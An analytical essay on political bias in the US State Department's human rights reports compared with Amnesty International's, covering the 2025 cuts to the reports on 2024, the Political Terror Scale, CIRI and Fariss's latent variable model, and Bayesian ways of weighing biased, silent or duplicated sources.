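Economists who study official growth figures have a better standard. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, compared government-reported growth with satellite measurements of each country's light at night. Growing economies generally give off more light, and a finance ministry can't easily fake that light.

According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Martinez compared how much reported GDP rises for a given increase in light in democracies and autocracies, and found that it rises more in autocracies. He calculated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

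Night-time light is also an imperfect measure of an economy, because a bank can double its business without using more light. Martinez has to assume that the relationship between light and actual growth is the same under both kinds of government, once he has accounted for other differences between countries. Economists who let that relationship vary from country to country have estimated much less manipulation.

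But he can check whether the pattern looks like lying. The overstatement is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker constraints. In a Q&A with the Harris School of Public Policy, he explained that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can verify, such as international trade, and inflate public investment and government consumption instead. A real difference in how much light economies give off would not obviously produce that pattern.

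In these studies, satellite data and Amnesty's reports both serve as imperfect measures whose errors the researchers hope are unrelated to the bias they are looking for. That hope is safer with satellite data, because donors and finance ministry press releases don't affect what a satellite records, but satellites can't count beatings in a police station.

The closest equivalent in human rights is evidence that emerges after a regime has lost power. In its report on 1982, the State Department wrote that the conduct of Guatemala's armed forces had improved by late in the year. A UN-sponsored truth commission later registered 23,671 arbitrary executions and 6,159 disappearances, most of them between 1980 and 1983, and found that the state had committed genocide. Amnesty's reports from the time were much closer to these findings. The American government also had better information than it included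 in its human rights report. A CIA cable from February 1982 described orders to destroy towns that cooperated with the guerrillas.

On the Political Terror Scale, this enormous difference amounts to one level. Throughout the genocide, coders gave Guatemala a 4 based on the State Department's reports and a 5 based on Amnesty's. The Amnesty-based score had been 5, the worst level, since 1977, so it could not worsen when the mass killing began. Truth commissions are a better standard than either score, but few countries hold them, their findings come years later, and they miss victims whose names nobody recorded.

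### Using an NGO report to judge an official one

NGO reports are most useful for finding specific omissions. If Amnesty gives a date, a place and a victim's name for an abuse that the State Department doesn't mention, a reader can investigate that case. NGO reports are also useful for testing whether the gap between Amnesty's and the State Department's accounts varies with American interests, as long as nothing suggests that Amnesty's own standards shifted at the same time.

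Amnesty's reports are a poor guide to the size of the State Department's error, since part of any gap between the two may be Amnesty's own error. They also can't show whether a country has improved over several decades, given what happened to Brazil's scores. The number of Amnesty documents is an even worse guide, and a language model should not use it to measure cruelty, because it will probably find far more Amnesty material on abuses in Turkey than in Burundi.

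An NGO's silence is also weak evidence. Filling Amnesty's 2013 gap with the State Department's own score would mean comparing the department's score with itself.

Some disputes, however, can be settled without a common standard. One credible report of significant abuse in El Salvador makes the State Department's summary for 2024 false, even if Amnesty was too harsh about everything else.

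## Does an official source's bias stay the same over time?

Most of the comparisons with Amnesty International stop around 2012, and the State Department's reports have changed too much for a reader to measure their bias once and apply the same correction to every year. Since the 1970s, Congress and successive administrations have changed which countries and abuses the reports cover and who has final approval of the text.

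### Changes before 2024

The Congressional Research Service notes that officials were at first uneasy about publicly describing conditions in other countries, especially allies, and that critics found the first reports thin and lacking objectivity. Around 1980 the reports expanded from aid recipients to all UN members, including rivals such as the Soviet Union, about which officials had less reason to hold back.

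Around 1990 the department's favouritism towards allies faded and its average scores converged with Amnesty's. Suppose, as an invented example, that the department rated allies half a level too favourably from 1976 to 1989 and fairly from 1990 to 2012. A researcher who pooled all 37 years would find an average bias of about 0.2 of a level (14 × 0.5 ÷ 37). Correcting every year's scores by that amount would leave the early ones too favourable to allies and make the later ones too harsh.

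The list of topics was growing too. Congress gradually required coverage of refugees, antisemitism, press freedom and coercion in population control, and in December 2023 it added governments that pursue their critics abroad. The department also added topics on its own. More topics mean more allegations, so to anyone counting allegations, the world would seem to be getting worse partly because the list had grown.

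An administration can also drop a topic. In the reports on 2017, the first Trump administration removed the subsection on reproductive rights and covered only coercion in population control, a narrower topic. The Biden administration later brought the subject back. Rebecca Cordell and four other political scientists studied how the reports' content changed after presidential transitions in *Changing Standards or Political Whim?* (2020).

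The two explanations in that title are hard to separate using only one edition. A change of standards should apply to every country and might outlast the president who made it. The reproductive rights cut applied to every country, so it didn't obviously favour friends over enemies, but it lasted only until the other party took office. Bagozzi and Berliner's data end in 2012, which is too early to show which explanation is right.

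### How the Trump administration rewrote the reports on 2024

The department had largely completed the next set of reports by the end of the Biden administration, according to CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador*. Under the second Trump administration, the department spent months cutting them and published them on August 12, 2025, after the legal deadline of February 25.

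The public broadcaster NPR obtained the memo that told editors what to cut, and described it in *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*, a story on the site of WBHM, an Alabama member station. Editors were to remove roughly two-thirds of the content overall, including whole categories of abuse that were not "explicitly required by statute". In the remaining categories, they were to keep one "illustrative incident" for each kind of violation, however common it was. NPR found that the published reports were about one third as long as the previous year's.

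The new reports have no dedicated discussion of the right to a fair trial, privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of assembly and association (except for workers), or the right to take part in elections and public affairs. All of these rights are in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under the memo, editors also had to remove references to government corruption, violence against minorities and gay and transgender people, sexual violence against children, and harassment of human rights organisations. According to the New Lines Institute's *2024 U.S. Human Rights Report*, the department also left out the warning signs of mass atrocities that it had previously included.

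The cuts were deeper for some countries than for others. Taylor's *Washington Post* article, *Rubio recasts long-held beliefs with cuts to U.S. human rights reports*, compares the old and new wording on El Salvador, and the Bush Center's *What to Know About the State Department's New Human Rights Reports* gives the word counts for Israel.

| | Report on 2023 | Report on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, summary | "significant human rights issues", including killings, enforced disappearance and torture | "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses" |
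| El Salvador, prisons | "harsh and life-threatening" conditions | no reference to poor conditions |
| Hungary, corruption | extensive documentation | none |
| Israel, length | more than 22,000 words | fewer than 1,500 words |

Between the two El Salvador reports, the Trump administration gained a reason to describe the country more favorably, because the Salvadoran government agreed to imprison migrants deported from the United States. Several Venezuelans sent there in 2025 later described repeated beatings. The second report covers 2024, so their accounts can't prove its summary false, but they make a sudden improvement in Salvadoran prisons harder to believe.

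### Was it shortening or favouritism?

The department said it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful, follow the legal requirements more closely, and align them with the president's executive orders. In an appendix quoted by ABC 17 News, it defended removing statistics on the grounds that "in the age of the internet, the underlying data are generally available". A senior official said that American policy on human rights had not changed. James Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, praised the new reports as easier to read.

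Elliott Abrams gives this view some support in his review for the Council on Foreign Relations. He objected to the El Salvador entry but called the new reports "a creditable effort" overall. He also recalled that the annual volume already ran to more than 1,500 pages in the early 1980s and had become unbalanced, which suggests that a long report is not necessarily an honest one.

According to the Washington Examiner's *State Department releases first human rights report after reshuffling*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had made the more serious charge that the bureau producing the reports served left-wing activists with grudges against "anti-woke" leaders. If he was right, the older reports were biased as well, and some of the changes could be corrections. The reports' good reputation doesn't disprove his charge, but comparing the department's scores before 2025 with Amnesty's could test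 it. If the charge is true, the department's scores should have been harsher than Amnesty's for conservative governments but not for similar left-wing ones.

But neither brevity nor the law explains the new summary on El Salvador, because torture is one of the gross violations that the statute still requires the department to report. Hungary's report has the same reassuring sentence, but the case is less clear. Much of the earlier criticism of Hungary concerned corruption, which the new reports leave out. With a shorter list of abuses, the sentence could be true of a government that the department had criticised at length a year before, though it would still mislead a reader who didn't know the list had been shortened.

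The department also added criticism while it was making cuts. It accused Brazil's left-wing government of "disproportionately suppressing the speech" of supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president and an ally of Donald Trump. In France it found "credible reports of serious restrictions on freedom of expression", and it described Britain's enforcement of media laws as "two-tier". NPR noticed that most country reports barely mention free speech, but the one on Britain extensively documents restrictions on hate speech. The editing memo had singled out 20 countries for review by a political appointee, including Britain, Germany, Canada, Israel and Ukraine.

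Report length is weaker evidence of favouritism. Cutting Israel's report to one third would have left about 7,300 words, and the published version was a fifth of that length. But the report on Moldova, which critics don't name among the favoured countries, also shrank by more than 75%. The rule of one incident per category would shorten the worst abusers' reports most, regardless of their alliances, because those reports contained the most incidents. A government with two hundred documented cases of torture could end up with one example, the same number as a government with a single case.

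Amnesty International USA's *U.S. State Department's Human Rights Report Puts Politics Above Human Rights* (2025) charges that the department left things out of the surviving sections for some countries and not for others, which a general shortening wouldn't explain. Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025) likewise accuses the administration of manipulating the record of certain countries. Both organisations are parties to the dispute, and their examples, like the journalists', come from a small part of a set covering 198 countries and territories. Abrams found that the entries on Saudi Arabia and Egypt still list torture, which is evidence against any claim that the department excused all friendly governments.

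Comparing the embassy drafts with the published reports could settle much of this, because it would show what Washington added or removed for each country without using Amnesty as a standard. Each draft covers the same year as its published report, so changes in a country's human rights conditions could not explain the differences. Some of the edits would be ordinary corrections, but it would be hard to explain them all that way if they varied with how friendly the administration was with each government.

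Even without the drafts, the new slant looks different from the one researchers measured during the Cold War. In its reports on 2024, the department was lenient toward El Salvador and Israel but became harsher on Britain, France and Germany, all NATO allies. The slant now seems to depend on political sympathy with the administration, which a list of treaties won't capture.

### The reports on 2025

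The department was already planning more changes. On the day of the release, its spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, said she expected the next reports to have a clearer framework "of what matters to the Trump administration". In November 2025 the department reportedly instructed embassies to cover subjects including diversity, equity and inclusion policies, the prevalence of abortion, and gender-transition surgery among children.

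These topics are not in the statute, so the instructions are hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation that the department was cutting back to what the law required. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the department would also restore any of the rights it had dropped. In a letter of February 6, Members of Congress (2026) objected that the guidance departed from the reports' purpose of measuring governments against international human rights law. A country could now look worse than it did in the report on 2024 without changing its policies, because the department had begun to count an old policy against it.

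The reports on 2025 were due on February 25, 2026. On August 6, seven Democratic senators were still calling the report on 2024 the "most recent official report available" in a letter on Venezuela published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). News coverage from September onwards gives no sign that the department has released the new reports, though it may have. Their contents are therefore uncertain, and the November instructions show only what officials asked for.

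When the State Department's next reports appear, Venezuela will be a test of whether the department's bias shifts with US policy. In its report on 2024, the department listed credible reports of killings, disappearances and torture under Nicolás Maduro, whom Washington opposed. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and the Trump administration then recognised his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, as head of state. The senators write that more than three hundred political prisoners are still detained, and that a former head of Maduro's intelligence service is now defence minister.

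The country's relationship with Washington has therefore changed much more than the people running it have. If the department's reports become milder and Amnesty's do not, that would resemble the pattern Qian and Yanagizawa found when friendly governments joined the Security Council. The report on 2025 is an especially clear test because it should cover only Maduro's last full year, but officials will have finished it after the United States began supporting his successor.

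The leniency towards El Salvador seems to have continued in other documents. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that a State Department background paper prepared for immigration courts describes the country far more favorably than the long record of abuse allegations would suggest.

### What happened to the scores

The Political Terror Scale team has extended its data through 2024. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it still describes separate scores for each publisher, urges caution about averaging them, and advises researchers to choose the reports that suit their work. It announces no special treatment for the State Department's reports on 2024. The Quality of Government Institute, a Swedish research centre that redistributes the data, also still lists the department as one of the three sources.

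Keeping the scores separate protects researchers because they can see the State Department series diverge from the others. But the advice to choose the more suitable publisher works only if the same publisher is more suitable for the whole period. The department's reports might be the better choice for 2005, when they covered countries that Amnesty did not, and the worse one for 2024.

Israel's State Department score for 2024 improved by one level as the department cut more than 93% of the words in its report on Israel. Coders give the milder score when in doubt, and a report with one example per category leaves more room for doubt. The cuts could explain the improvement, though a coder might also have given a 3 to a longer report with the same wording about intensity.

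The new State Department reports create a different problem for CIRI, the rival index, and its successor CIRIGHTS. CIRI's coders start from the State Department's text, and they score freedoms such as assembly, movement and fair elections as well as physical integrity rights. The new reports have no sections on those freedoms. Coders can look for the missing facts elsewhere, but then a change in the score may reflect the change of source.

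### Old weights on new reports

Someone building a language model might measure how well the State Department's reports from 1976 to 2023 agree with other evidence, and set the source's weight accordingly. The next edition has the same title, publisher and website, and the model could not tell from these that editors had removed two-thirds of the text. It would give the new edition the trust that careful officers had earned over decades, even though different people produced it under different instructions.

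A learned correction for bias can do more damage than a general level of trust, because the correction points the wrong way if the bias reverses. A model trained to correct for the Cold War finding that the department was too kind to American allies would treat the 2024 report on Britain as understating the problems there, although critics complain that the department exaggerated them.

Discarding the whole record each time a president changes would also be a mistake. The reports from the 1990s are no less accurate because of what editors did in 2025, and an entry from 2023 remains useful evidence about 2023. A model should weight each edition separately, and often each section and country within it. A new edition will have had few outside checks at first, so the model should be less sure of its weight, in either direction, until people have compared the text with other evidence.

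### Silence and denial

The department's reports on 2024 changed in two ways that a careless reader could confuse. The department dropped its section on fair trials, which leaves readers without its assessment, but it explicitly denied that there were credible reports of significant abuses in El Salvador.

How much silence reveals depends on whether the author would have spoken up. Before seeing a report, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a country's courts hold unfair trials routinely or that they don't. Under the old format, in this invented case, the department would stay silent about routine unfair trials 5% of the time, and would stay silent 90% of the time if there were none. The rule for updating is:

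odds of abuse after reading = odds before × (chance of silence if there is abuse ÷ chance of silence if there is none)

The fraction is 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or 1 to 18, so silence lowers the probability of routine unfair trials from 50% to about 5%. Once the department drops the section for every country, it will be silent whether or not unfair trials are routine. The fraction becomes 1 ÷ 1, so silence is no longer evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

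A denial is different because it makes a claim that other evidence can contradict. The more readily an author would make a false denial, the less it should change a reader's mind. Suppose the department would deny wrongdoing by a friendly government 95% of the time if that government were innocent and 80% if it were guilty. A reader who thought guilt was 50% likely should then lower that estimate only to about 46%. The estimate should fall much further if the author almost never wrote such a denial about a guilty government.

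By describing a single "illustrative incident", the department has confirmed at least one case but said nothing about any others, so the example establishes only a minimum.

A language model could easily mistake a source's omission of a problem for a denial that the problem exists. Suppose someone asks whether a country's trials became fairer in 2024, and the model retrieves the last two State Department reports. The first has several paragraphs on unfair trials and the second has none, so the model answers that the department no longer reports any problem. Each word of that answer is defensible, but the person asking will take it to mean that the trials improved. To answer accurately, the model would need to say that the department dropped the subject for every country, then look for evidence from a source that still covers it.

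## How can biased reports be combined into one estimate?

People who read the State Department's and Amnesty's reports on the same country still want one answer, as do people who ask a language model. Scholars who build human rights data have tried four approaches: giving one publisher's scores priority over the other's, keeping the scores separate, estimating the bias and subtracting it, and treating every report as an imperfect measure of conditions that nobody can observe directly.

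### Letting Amnesty overrule the State Department

CIRI, the index that merges its sources, has the simplest rule. Its coders first use the State Department's report to score four abuses (killing, disappearance, torture and political imprisonment) from 0 for frequent to 2 for none. They then check Amnesty's report and follow it wherever the two disagree. CIRI's founders wrote that most scholars consider this step necessary to remove a potential bias in favour of US allies.

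The rule works only for countries that Amnesty covered. For the others, the coder has nothing to check the department's report against, so any bias in it carries over into the score. CIRI therefore contains corrected and uncorrected scores that look the same in the spreadsheet.

The gaps in Amnesty's coverage would matter little if they were random, but Amnesty is less likely to cover small countries and rich ones. Suppose the State Department overstates the human rights records of all US allies equally. Using Amnesty's reports, CIRI's coders will correct this bias for most of the poor allies but leave it in place for more of the rich ones. A scholar who then uses CIRI's scores to test whether wealth improves human rights will find that it does, partly because of which countries Amnesty covers.

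The rule can also discard good evidence. If the department reports worse torture in an allied country than Amnesty does, CIRI's coders still use Amnesty's account, even though American diplomats have little reason to invent abuses by an ally.

### Keeping the scores apart

The Political Terror Scale team used to answer questions about averaging two publishers' scores with what it calls "a fair amount of hand-waving", and its main data file included an average for each year. The team later opposed averaging. For some countries, when the two scores differ, the same publisher's score is nearly always higher, so averaging doesn't cancel out one publisher's bias.

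In the notation used earlier, with T for the truth and s and a for the two publishers' errors, averaging gives:

average = T + (s + a) ÷ 2

Suppose the department scores an ally half a level too leniently and Amnesty scores it correctly. The average of the two scores is then a quarter of a level too lenient. If Amnesty is instead half a level too harsh, the errors cancel and the average is correct, but only by luck. A reader can't tell from the two scores alone which case applies.

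Missing reports can also distort an average. An ally might get a 2 from the department's reports and a 4 from Amnesty's every year, for an average of 3. If Amnesty published nothing on 2013, the average for that year would be the department's 2, and the data would show a sudden improvement followed by a relapse even though nothing in the country had changed. Haschke's codebook describes a partial safeguard, a code beside each missing score that gives the reason for the gap. For instance, the State Department publishes reports on Andorra and Liechtenstein that the team has never scored, and the code lets a user distinguish these cases from countries with no report.

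Keeping the scores separate is honest, but it leaves users to resolve any disagreement between them. A scholar can run an analysis twice, once with each publisher's scores, and check whether the conclusion changes. That doesn't help someone who wants to know whether prisoners in Colombia are likely to be tortured. A language model could give that person both accounts and name the publishers, which is better than giving a false average, but if the accounts conflict, the person still won't have an answer.

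### Predicting the bias and subtracting it

The political scientists who extended the Poe team's comparison to later years also proposed a correction. They advised dropping everything before 1980 because the State Department's early coverage was so selective. (CIRI's data begin in 1981 for the same reason.) For the remaining years, they predicted the gap between the two scores from features of a country that matter to American strategy, such as trade and alliances. Then, in simplified form:

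corrected score = PTS-S − predicted gap

Suppose the department's report gives an ally a 2, and countries with that ally's profile usually score 0.6 of a level better from the department than from Amnesty. The predicted gap is −0.6, so the corrected score is 2.6. When the researchers needed whole numbers, they rounded to the nearest one, which makes this a 3. A predicted gap of −0.4 would give 2.4, which rounds back to 2, so whole-number scores leave smaller biases uncorrected. The researchers re-ran a published study of territorial conflict and repression to show that such corrections can change a scholar's conclusions, and they got similar results with unrounded scores.

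Unlike CIRI's rule, this method can be applied to countries that Amnesty doesn't cover, because the prediction requires only a country's strategic profile. But it assumes that the department treats these countries the way it treats similar ones that Amnesty does cover.

A more serious problem is that the gap also includes Amnesty's errors, which the regression treats as the department's. If Amnesty writes more harshly about countries that get American military aid, the correction will make the department's scores for those countries too harsh. The method also gives every country with the same profile the same correction, whether the embassy there drafted a candid report or a whitewash.

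### Treating the truth as unseen

A latent variable model treats the true level of abuse as unobserved and each report as an imperfect sign of it, so no single publisher's report sets the standard. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners infer a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here, countries take the place of pupils and sources take the place of questions.

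Fariss (2014) built the best-known version in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, covering 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010. He used thirteen indicators, eight of which are scores that coders derived from Amnesty's and the State Department's reports: PTS-S, PTS-A, the four CIRI components and two torture scales. The other five, which scholars compiled mainly from news and historical sources, record whether a government carried out genocide, mass killing or political executions in a given year.

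If every scale runs so that a higher number means better treatment, the model is:

P(yᵢₜⱼ = k) = F(αₜⱼₖ − βⱼθᵢₜ) − F(αₜⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ − βⱼθᵢₜ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, t, j | the country, the year and the source (or indicator) |
| yᵢₜⱼ | the score that source j gives country i in year t |
| k | one of the possible scores, from worst to best |
| θᵢₜ | the country's true respect for physical integrity rights that year, which nobody observes (this θ has nothing to do with the Security Council effect) |
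| βⱼ | the slope, or how closely source j's scores follow the truth |
| αₜⱼₖ | the cutpoint, or bar, between score k and the next one up |
| F | the logistic curve, F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 |

The lowest cutpoint is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity, so the probabilities of all the scores add up to 1.

An invented country has θ = 0 and is rated on a three-level torture score with a slope of 1. If the two bars are at −1 and 1, the country has a 27% chance of the worst score, 46% of the middle one and 27% of the best. If the monitors become stricter and both bars rise by 1, the country has a 50% chance of the worst score and a 12% chance of the best, even though its treatment of prisoners hasn't changed.

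The cutpoints have a subscript t for the year because, Fariss argues, monitors have come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. The information effect covers only the first two of these changes. The torture section of the State Department's report on Guatemala had 329 words for 1981 and 3,669 for 2001. CIRI's coders scored torture as frequent in both years, but they had far more information for 2001. Courts have changed their standards too. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights announced that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future.

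Fariss lets the bars change over time for the eight report-based scores but keeps them fixed for the five records of mass killing. He does this because massacres are harder to miss than beatings, and because scholars revise the records of mass killing when new evidence emerges, whereas old State Department reports are left as written. He also assumes, before using the data, that a country's θ in one year is probably close to its θ the year before. He then estimates the levels, slopes and bars together.

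The model fits the slopes from the data, and they act as source weights. The more closely a source's scores follow the common pattern, the steeper its slope and the more it moves the estimate.

Average global respect for physical integrity rights improves from the late 1970s onwards in the model with moving bars, but barely changes over the decades in the model with fixed bars. The moving-bar model also fits the data better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It scores 53,706 against 55,027 on a measure where lower is better and a difference of 10 is substantial. Using the corrected scores, Fariss found that countries that ratified the UN Convention Against Torture treated people better, which contradicts earlier studies that used the uncorrected scores.

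### Is the improvement in the data or in the assumptions?

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) tested this by replacing every indicator of lesser abuse, including all the torture and imprisonment scores, with random numbers and rerunning Fariss's model. The model produced the same improving trend. When they loosened his assumptions so that all the indicators could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

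A little algebra explains how random numbers could produce the same trend. Add any amount c to every country's θ in one year, and raise each report-based bar that year by βⱼc:

(αₜⱼₖ + βⱼc) − βⱼ(θᵢₜ + c) = αₜⱼₖ − βⱼθᵢₜ

If every government behaved better in a given year and every monitor became stricter by a matching amount, the report-based scores would be the same as if neither had changed. Apart from a weak pull towards the previous year's values, only indicators with fixed thresholds can separate the two cases, and the only such indicators are the five records of mass killing. The trend therefore has to come almost entirely from those records.

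In their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov extend the model to 2050 using simulated data. The world's score keeps rising strongly if mass killings repeat their pattern from 2001 to 2010, but doesn't rise if they repeat their pattern from 1981 to 1990. The simulations use random numbers for the lesser abuses, and these hardly affect the score.

The disagreement is about why the report-based scores stayed flat while mass killings became rarer. Governments may have improved across the board while monitors became stricter, or governments may have massacred fewer people but kept torturing prisoners much as before. Fariss's model assumes that massacres and beatings are signs of the same underlying thing, which rules out the second explanation regardless of the data.

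In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) replies to his critics that the standard has changed in how monitors write reports, not in how academics turn those reports into scores, which is where the critics had looked. He also offers simulations and further models that treat time differently and still show improvement. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Fariss is defending his own work and Cingranelli co-founded CIRI, one of the indexes that Fariss says hide the improvement.

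Researchers connected with the Political Terror Scale have tested whether standards changed over time. They trained 29 text-classifying programs on ten-year blocks of old reports and the scores that coders had given them, then had the programs score reports from 2012 to 2016. Programs trained on the earliest blocks gave the recent reports milder scores than the human coders had. To find out whether the coders had become stricter, the researchers removed the dates from State Department reports on 2005 and mixed them in with the reports that coders were scoring in 2016. The coders showed no sign of having become stricter, so the researchers concluded by elimination that the reports had changed.

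This gives Fariss limited support. A program trained on text from the early 1980s may score modern reports wrongly because the vocabulary is new, and the test of the coders spans only ten years. The team's results also conflict with his, because they show the clearest change in torture and political imprisonment, while Fariss found that imprisonment was the one CIRI component whose standard stayed the same. Even proof that standards changed wouldn't show how much governments had improved.

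Standards probably rose, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The dispute matters much less when comparing two countries in the same year, because raising the standard for every country doesn't affect their order. Fariss himself recommends the annual reports for such comparisons.

### A term for allies

Favouritism is a different problem because it doesn't change the standard for every country. Haschke and Arnon (2020), in *What bias?*, criticize scholars for lumping together a publisher's own bias, changing standards and information effects, which vary differently across countries and over time. Cutpoints that shift only by year can capture a standard that rises everywhere at once, but nothing in Fariss's equation can capture a State Department that is easier on Honduras than on Nicaragua in the same year.

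Fixing this would take one more term:

P(yᵢₜⱼ = k) = F(αₜⱼₖ − βⱼθᵢₜ − δⱼAᵢₜ) − F(αₜⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ − βⱼθᵢₜ − δⱼAᵢₜ)

Aᵢₜ is 1 if the country is a US ally that year and 0 if it isn't, and δⱼ (delta) is source j's favouritism. When δⱼ is positive, the source gives allies better scores than it gives other countries with the same true record. Since the department's treatment of allies changed around 1990, δ should be allowed to differ between periods too.

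The new term can't find a bias that every source shares. Suppose all of them flatter allies in proportion to their slopes, so that δⱼ = βⱼd for some amount d. Then:

βⱼθᵢₜ + βⱼdAᵢₜ = βⱼ(θᵢₜ + dAᵢₜ)

The model can estimate only the quantity inside the bracket, so its results will wrongly show allies treating people better by the amount d. Adding more sources with the same bias makes this wrong estimate more precise. The solution is to set δ to zero for at least one source, which means assuming in advance that this source is fair to allies. CIRI's coders make that assumption about Amnesty, and so does anyone who subtracts a predicted gap. A truth commission's findings would be a better choice where they exist.

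Events that every source misses distort a combined estimate, just as a shared bias does. Amnesty reported that in Bangladesh in 2015, plain-clothes officers arrested dozens of people and later denied knowing where they were. If nobody had found out about those arrests, they would be missing from every source, and no statistical model could recover them.

### Statements against interest

Readers can apply the reasoning behind a latent variable model to a single report without fitting the model. In an example with invented figures, a government source under-reports abuse by its allies and over-reports abuse by its adversaries. Before reading the source's report on a country, a reader thinks it 50% likely that the country commits grave abuses.

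| | Ally | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the source reports grave abuse where it exists | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that it reports grave abuse where there is none | 10% | 50% |
| Probability of grave abuse after a report of it | 83% | 66% |
| Probability of no grave abuse after a clean report | 64% | 91% |

The last two rows come from counting reports on a hypothetical 200 allies and 200 adversaries, where half of each group commits grave abuses. Among the allies, the source reports abuse in 50 guilty countries and 10 innocent ones, so 50 of its 60 accusations are true (83%). It gives clean reports to the other 50 guilty countries and the other 90 innocent ones, so 90 of its 140 clean reports are true (64%). Among the adversaries, 95 of its 145 accusations are true (66%), as are 50 of its 55 clean reports (91%).

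A politically biased source is most believable when it criticises a friend or clears an enemy, because it had a political reason not to. Such claims are called statements against interest. A reader who ignored politics and treated all 400 countries alike would give each accusation about a 71% chance of being true and each clean report about 72%. Those figures are too low for statements against interest and too high for the other reports.

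The right adjustment for bias depends on what the report says. In the example, the bias makes a clean report on an ally less believable and an accusation against an ally more believable. Subtracting a fixed correction ignores this difference and makes every report on an ally look somewhat worse, whatever the department wrote.

A reader should therefore take the passages on torture in Saudi Arabia and Egypt in the reports on 2024 very seriously. The department's account of torture in Venezuela under Maduro needs more support from other sources. It may be just as accurate, but the department would have been more willing to publish a false account of torture in Venezuela than in Saudi Arabia or Egypt.

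An accusation against an ally is strong evidence only if the source rarely makes false ones. If the source wrongly accused innocent allies more than about 26% of the time, perhaps because a careless embassy copied rumours, its accusations against allies would be weaker evidence than those against adversaries. An accusation also doesn't settle the matter if the abuse was unlikely to begin with. Starting from a probability of 10% instead of 50%, a report of abuse raises it to 36% for the ally and 17% for the adversary.

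Parts of a single sentence can also deserve different weights. When the State Department wrote of "only scattered abuses" by Chad's army, it admitted against its interest that abuses had happened. That admission deserves much more weight than the word "scattered", which favours the government. A reader should accept that the abuses happened and look elsewhere for evidence of how common they were.

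Someone also has to decide which countries count as allies. Anyone who classified Britain as an ally because of NATO would give too much weight to the department's recent criticism of its speech laws.

### When two sources are really one

If a source with the error rates in the ally column reports grave abuse, the probability that the abuse occurred is 83%. A second report from a source with the same error rates raises it to 96% if that source reached its conclusion independently, but leaves it at 83% if the source copied the first. If the second source copies half the time and otherwise investigates for itself, the probability is 87%, which is much closer to the result for one report than for two independent ones.

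This matters in practice because the publishers borrow so much from other groups. Haschke reprints State Department passages to train coders. The one on Turkey for 2019 repeats a Turkish human rights association's count of 840 abuse complaints it received. The one on Greece repeats Médecins Sans Frontières' findings in migrant centres, and the one on North Korea takes its estimates of forced labour from two NGOs. If the Turkish association's count also appeared in an Amnesty entry and a newspaper story, a language model that retrieved all three might describe the figure as widely confirmed.

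For averages there is a standard way to express the loss. If n sources are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ (rho), they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of three sources have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the sources together provide as much information as 1.5 independent sources. Adding more sources with the same correlation can never raise that number above two.

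Latent variable models are also vulnerable to this. Fariss's model assumes that the indicators' errors are independent once the true level of abuse is known. But his eight report-based scores come from just two publishers, and CIRI's four components use both. Even some of the mass-killing records, which are supposed to be the fixed baseline, use Amnesty or State Department reports as secondary sources. Fariss tried versions that relax the assumption for indicators within the same country and year, and the improving trend remained. The risk to the slopes is harder to dismiss, because a source that copies the others will follow the common pattern closely and may get a steep slope as a result.

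Sources can also omit the same facts, as American newspapers and the State Department may have done when both treated allies with a Security Council seat leniently.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a model should trace each claim to whoever first gathered it and count those people instead of the publications. Repetition can still add information. When an embassy repeats an NGO's allegation against a friendly government, it adds a diplomat's judgement, made against the embassy's own interest, to the NGO's evidence, and it may have checked the story with its own contacts first.

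The State Department may soon draw on fewer outside sources. Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department’s Restriction* (2026) responds to reports that the department has told its staff not to use NGOs and news outlets that promote transgender rights, racial justice or diversity programmes. The protesting organisations have an obvious interest in the matter and are relying on accounts of the guidance. If those accounts are right, the department's reports will share fewer sources with Amnesty's, so agreement between the two will be stronger evidence than it used to be. But when the department doesn't mention an abuse, that will be weaker evidence that the abuse didn't happen, at least where only the excluded groups were documenting it.

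## How do courts, asylum authorities and Wikipedia editors weigh these sources?

An asylum judge deciding whether a woman would be safe in Latvia has the State Department's report, perhaps one from Amnesty, and the woman's own account, and can't fit a latent variable model to them. Courts, asylum offices and Wikipedia's editors have had to make rules for weighing sources like these, and people with a stake in the result have argued over those rules for decades. The rules are the nearest thing to a tested answer to how language models should weigh such sources.

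### American courts

In the United States, immigration judges who work for the Justice Department hear asylum claims. An applicant who loses can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, in the same department, and then to a federal court of appeals. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies points out that officers and judges rely on the State Department's reports by statute and regulation. One provision lets a judge check applicants' truthfulness by comparing their testimony with these reports, and it mentions no other publisher's reports.

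Judges have long known that the State Department may be biased. In *Gramatikov v. Immigration and Naturalization Service*, a Bulgarian father and his two sons told the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, that the communists who had persecuted them still ran the country. The immigration service routinely asked the State Department for its opinion in such cases, and the department routinely answered that formerly communist countries no longer persecuted anticommunists. Chief Judge Posner (1997) wrote that this advice was not binding, and he acknowledged a "perennial concern" that the department "softpedals" abuses by countries the United States wants as friends.

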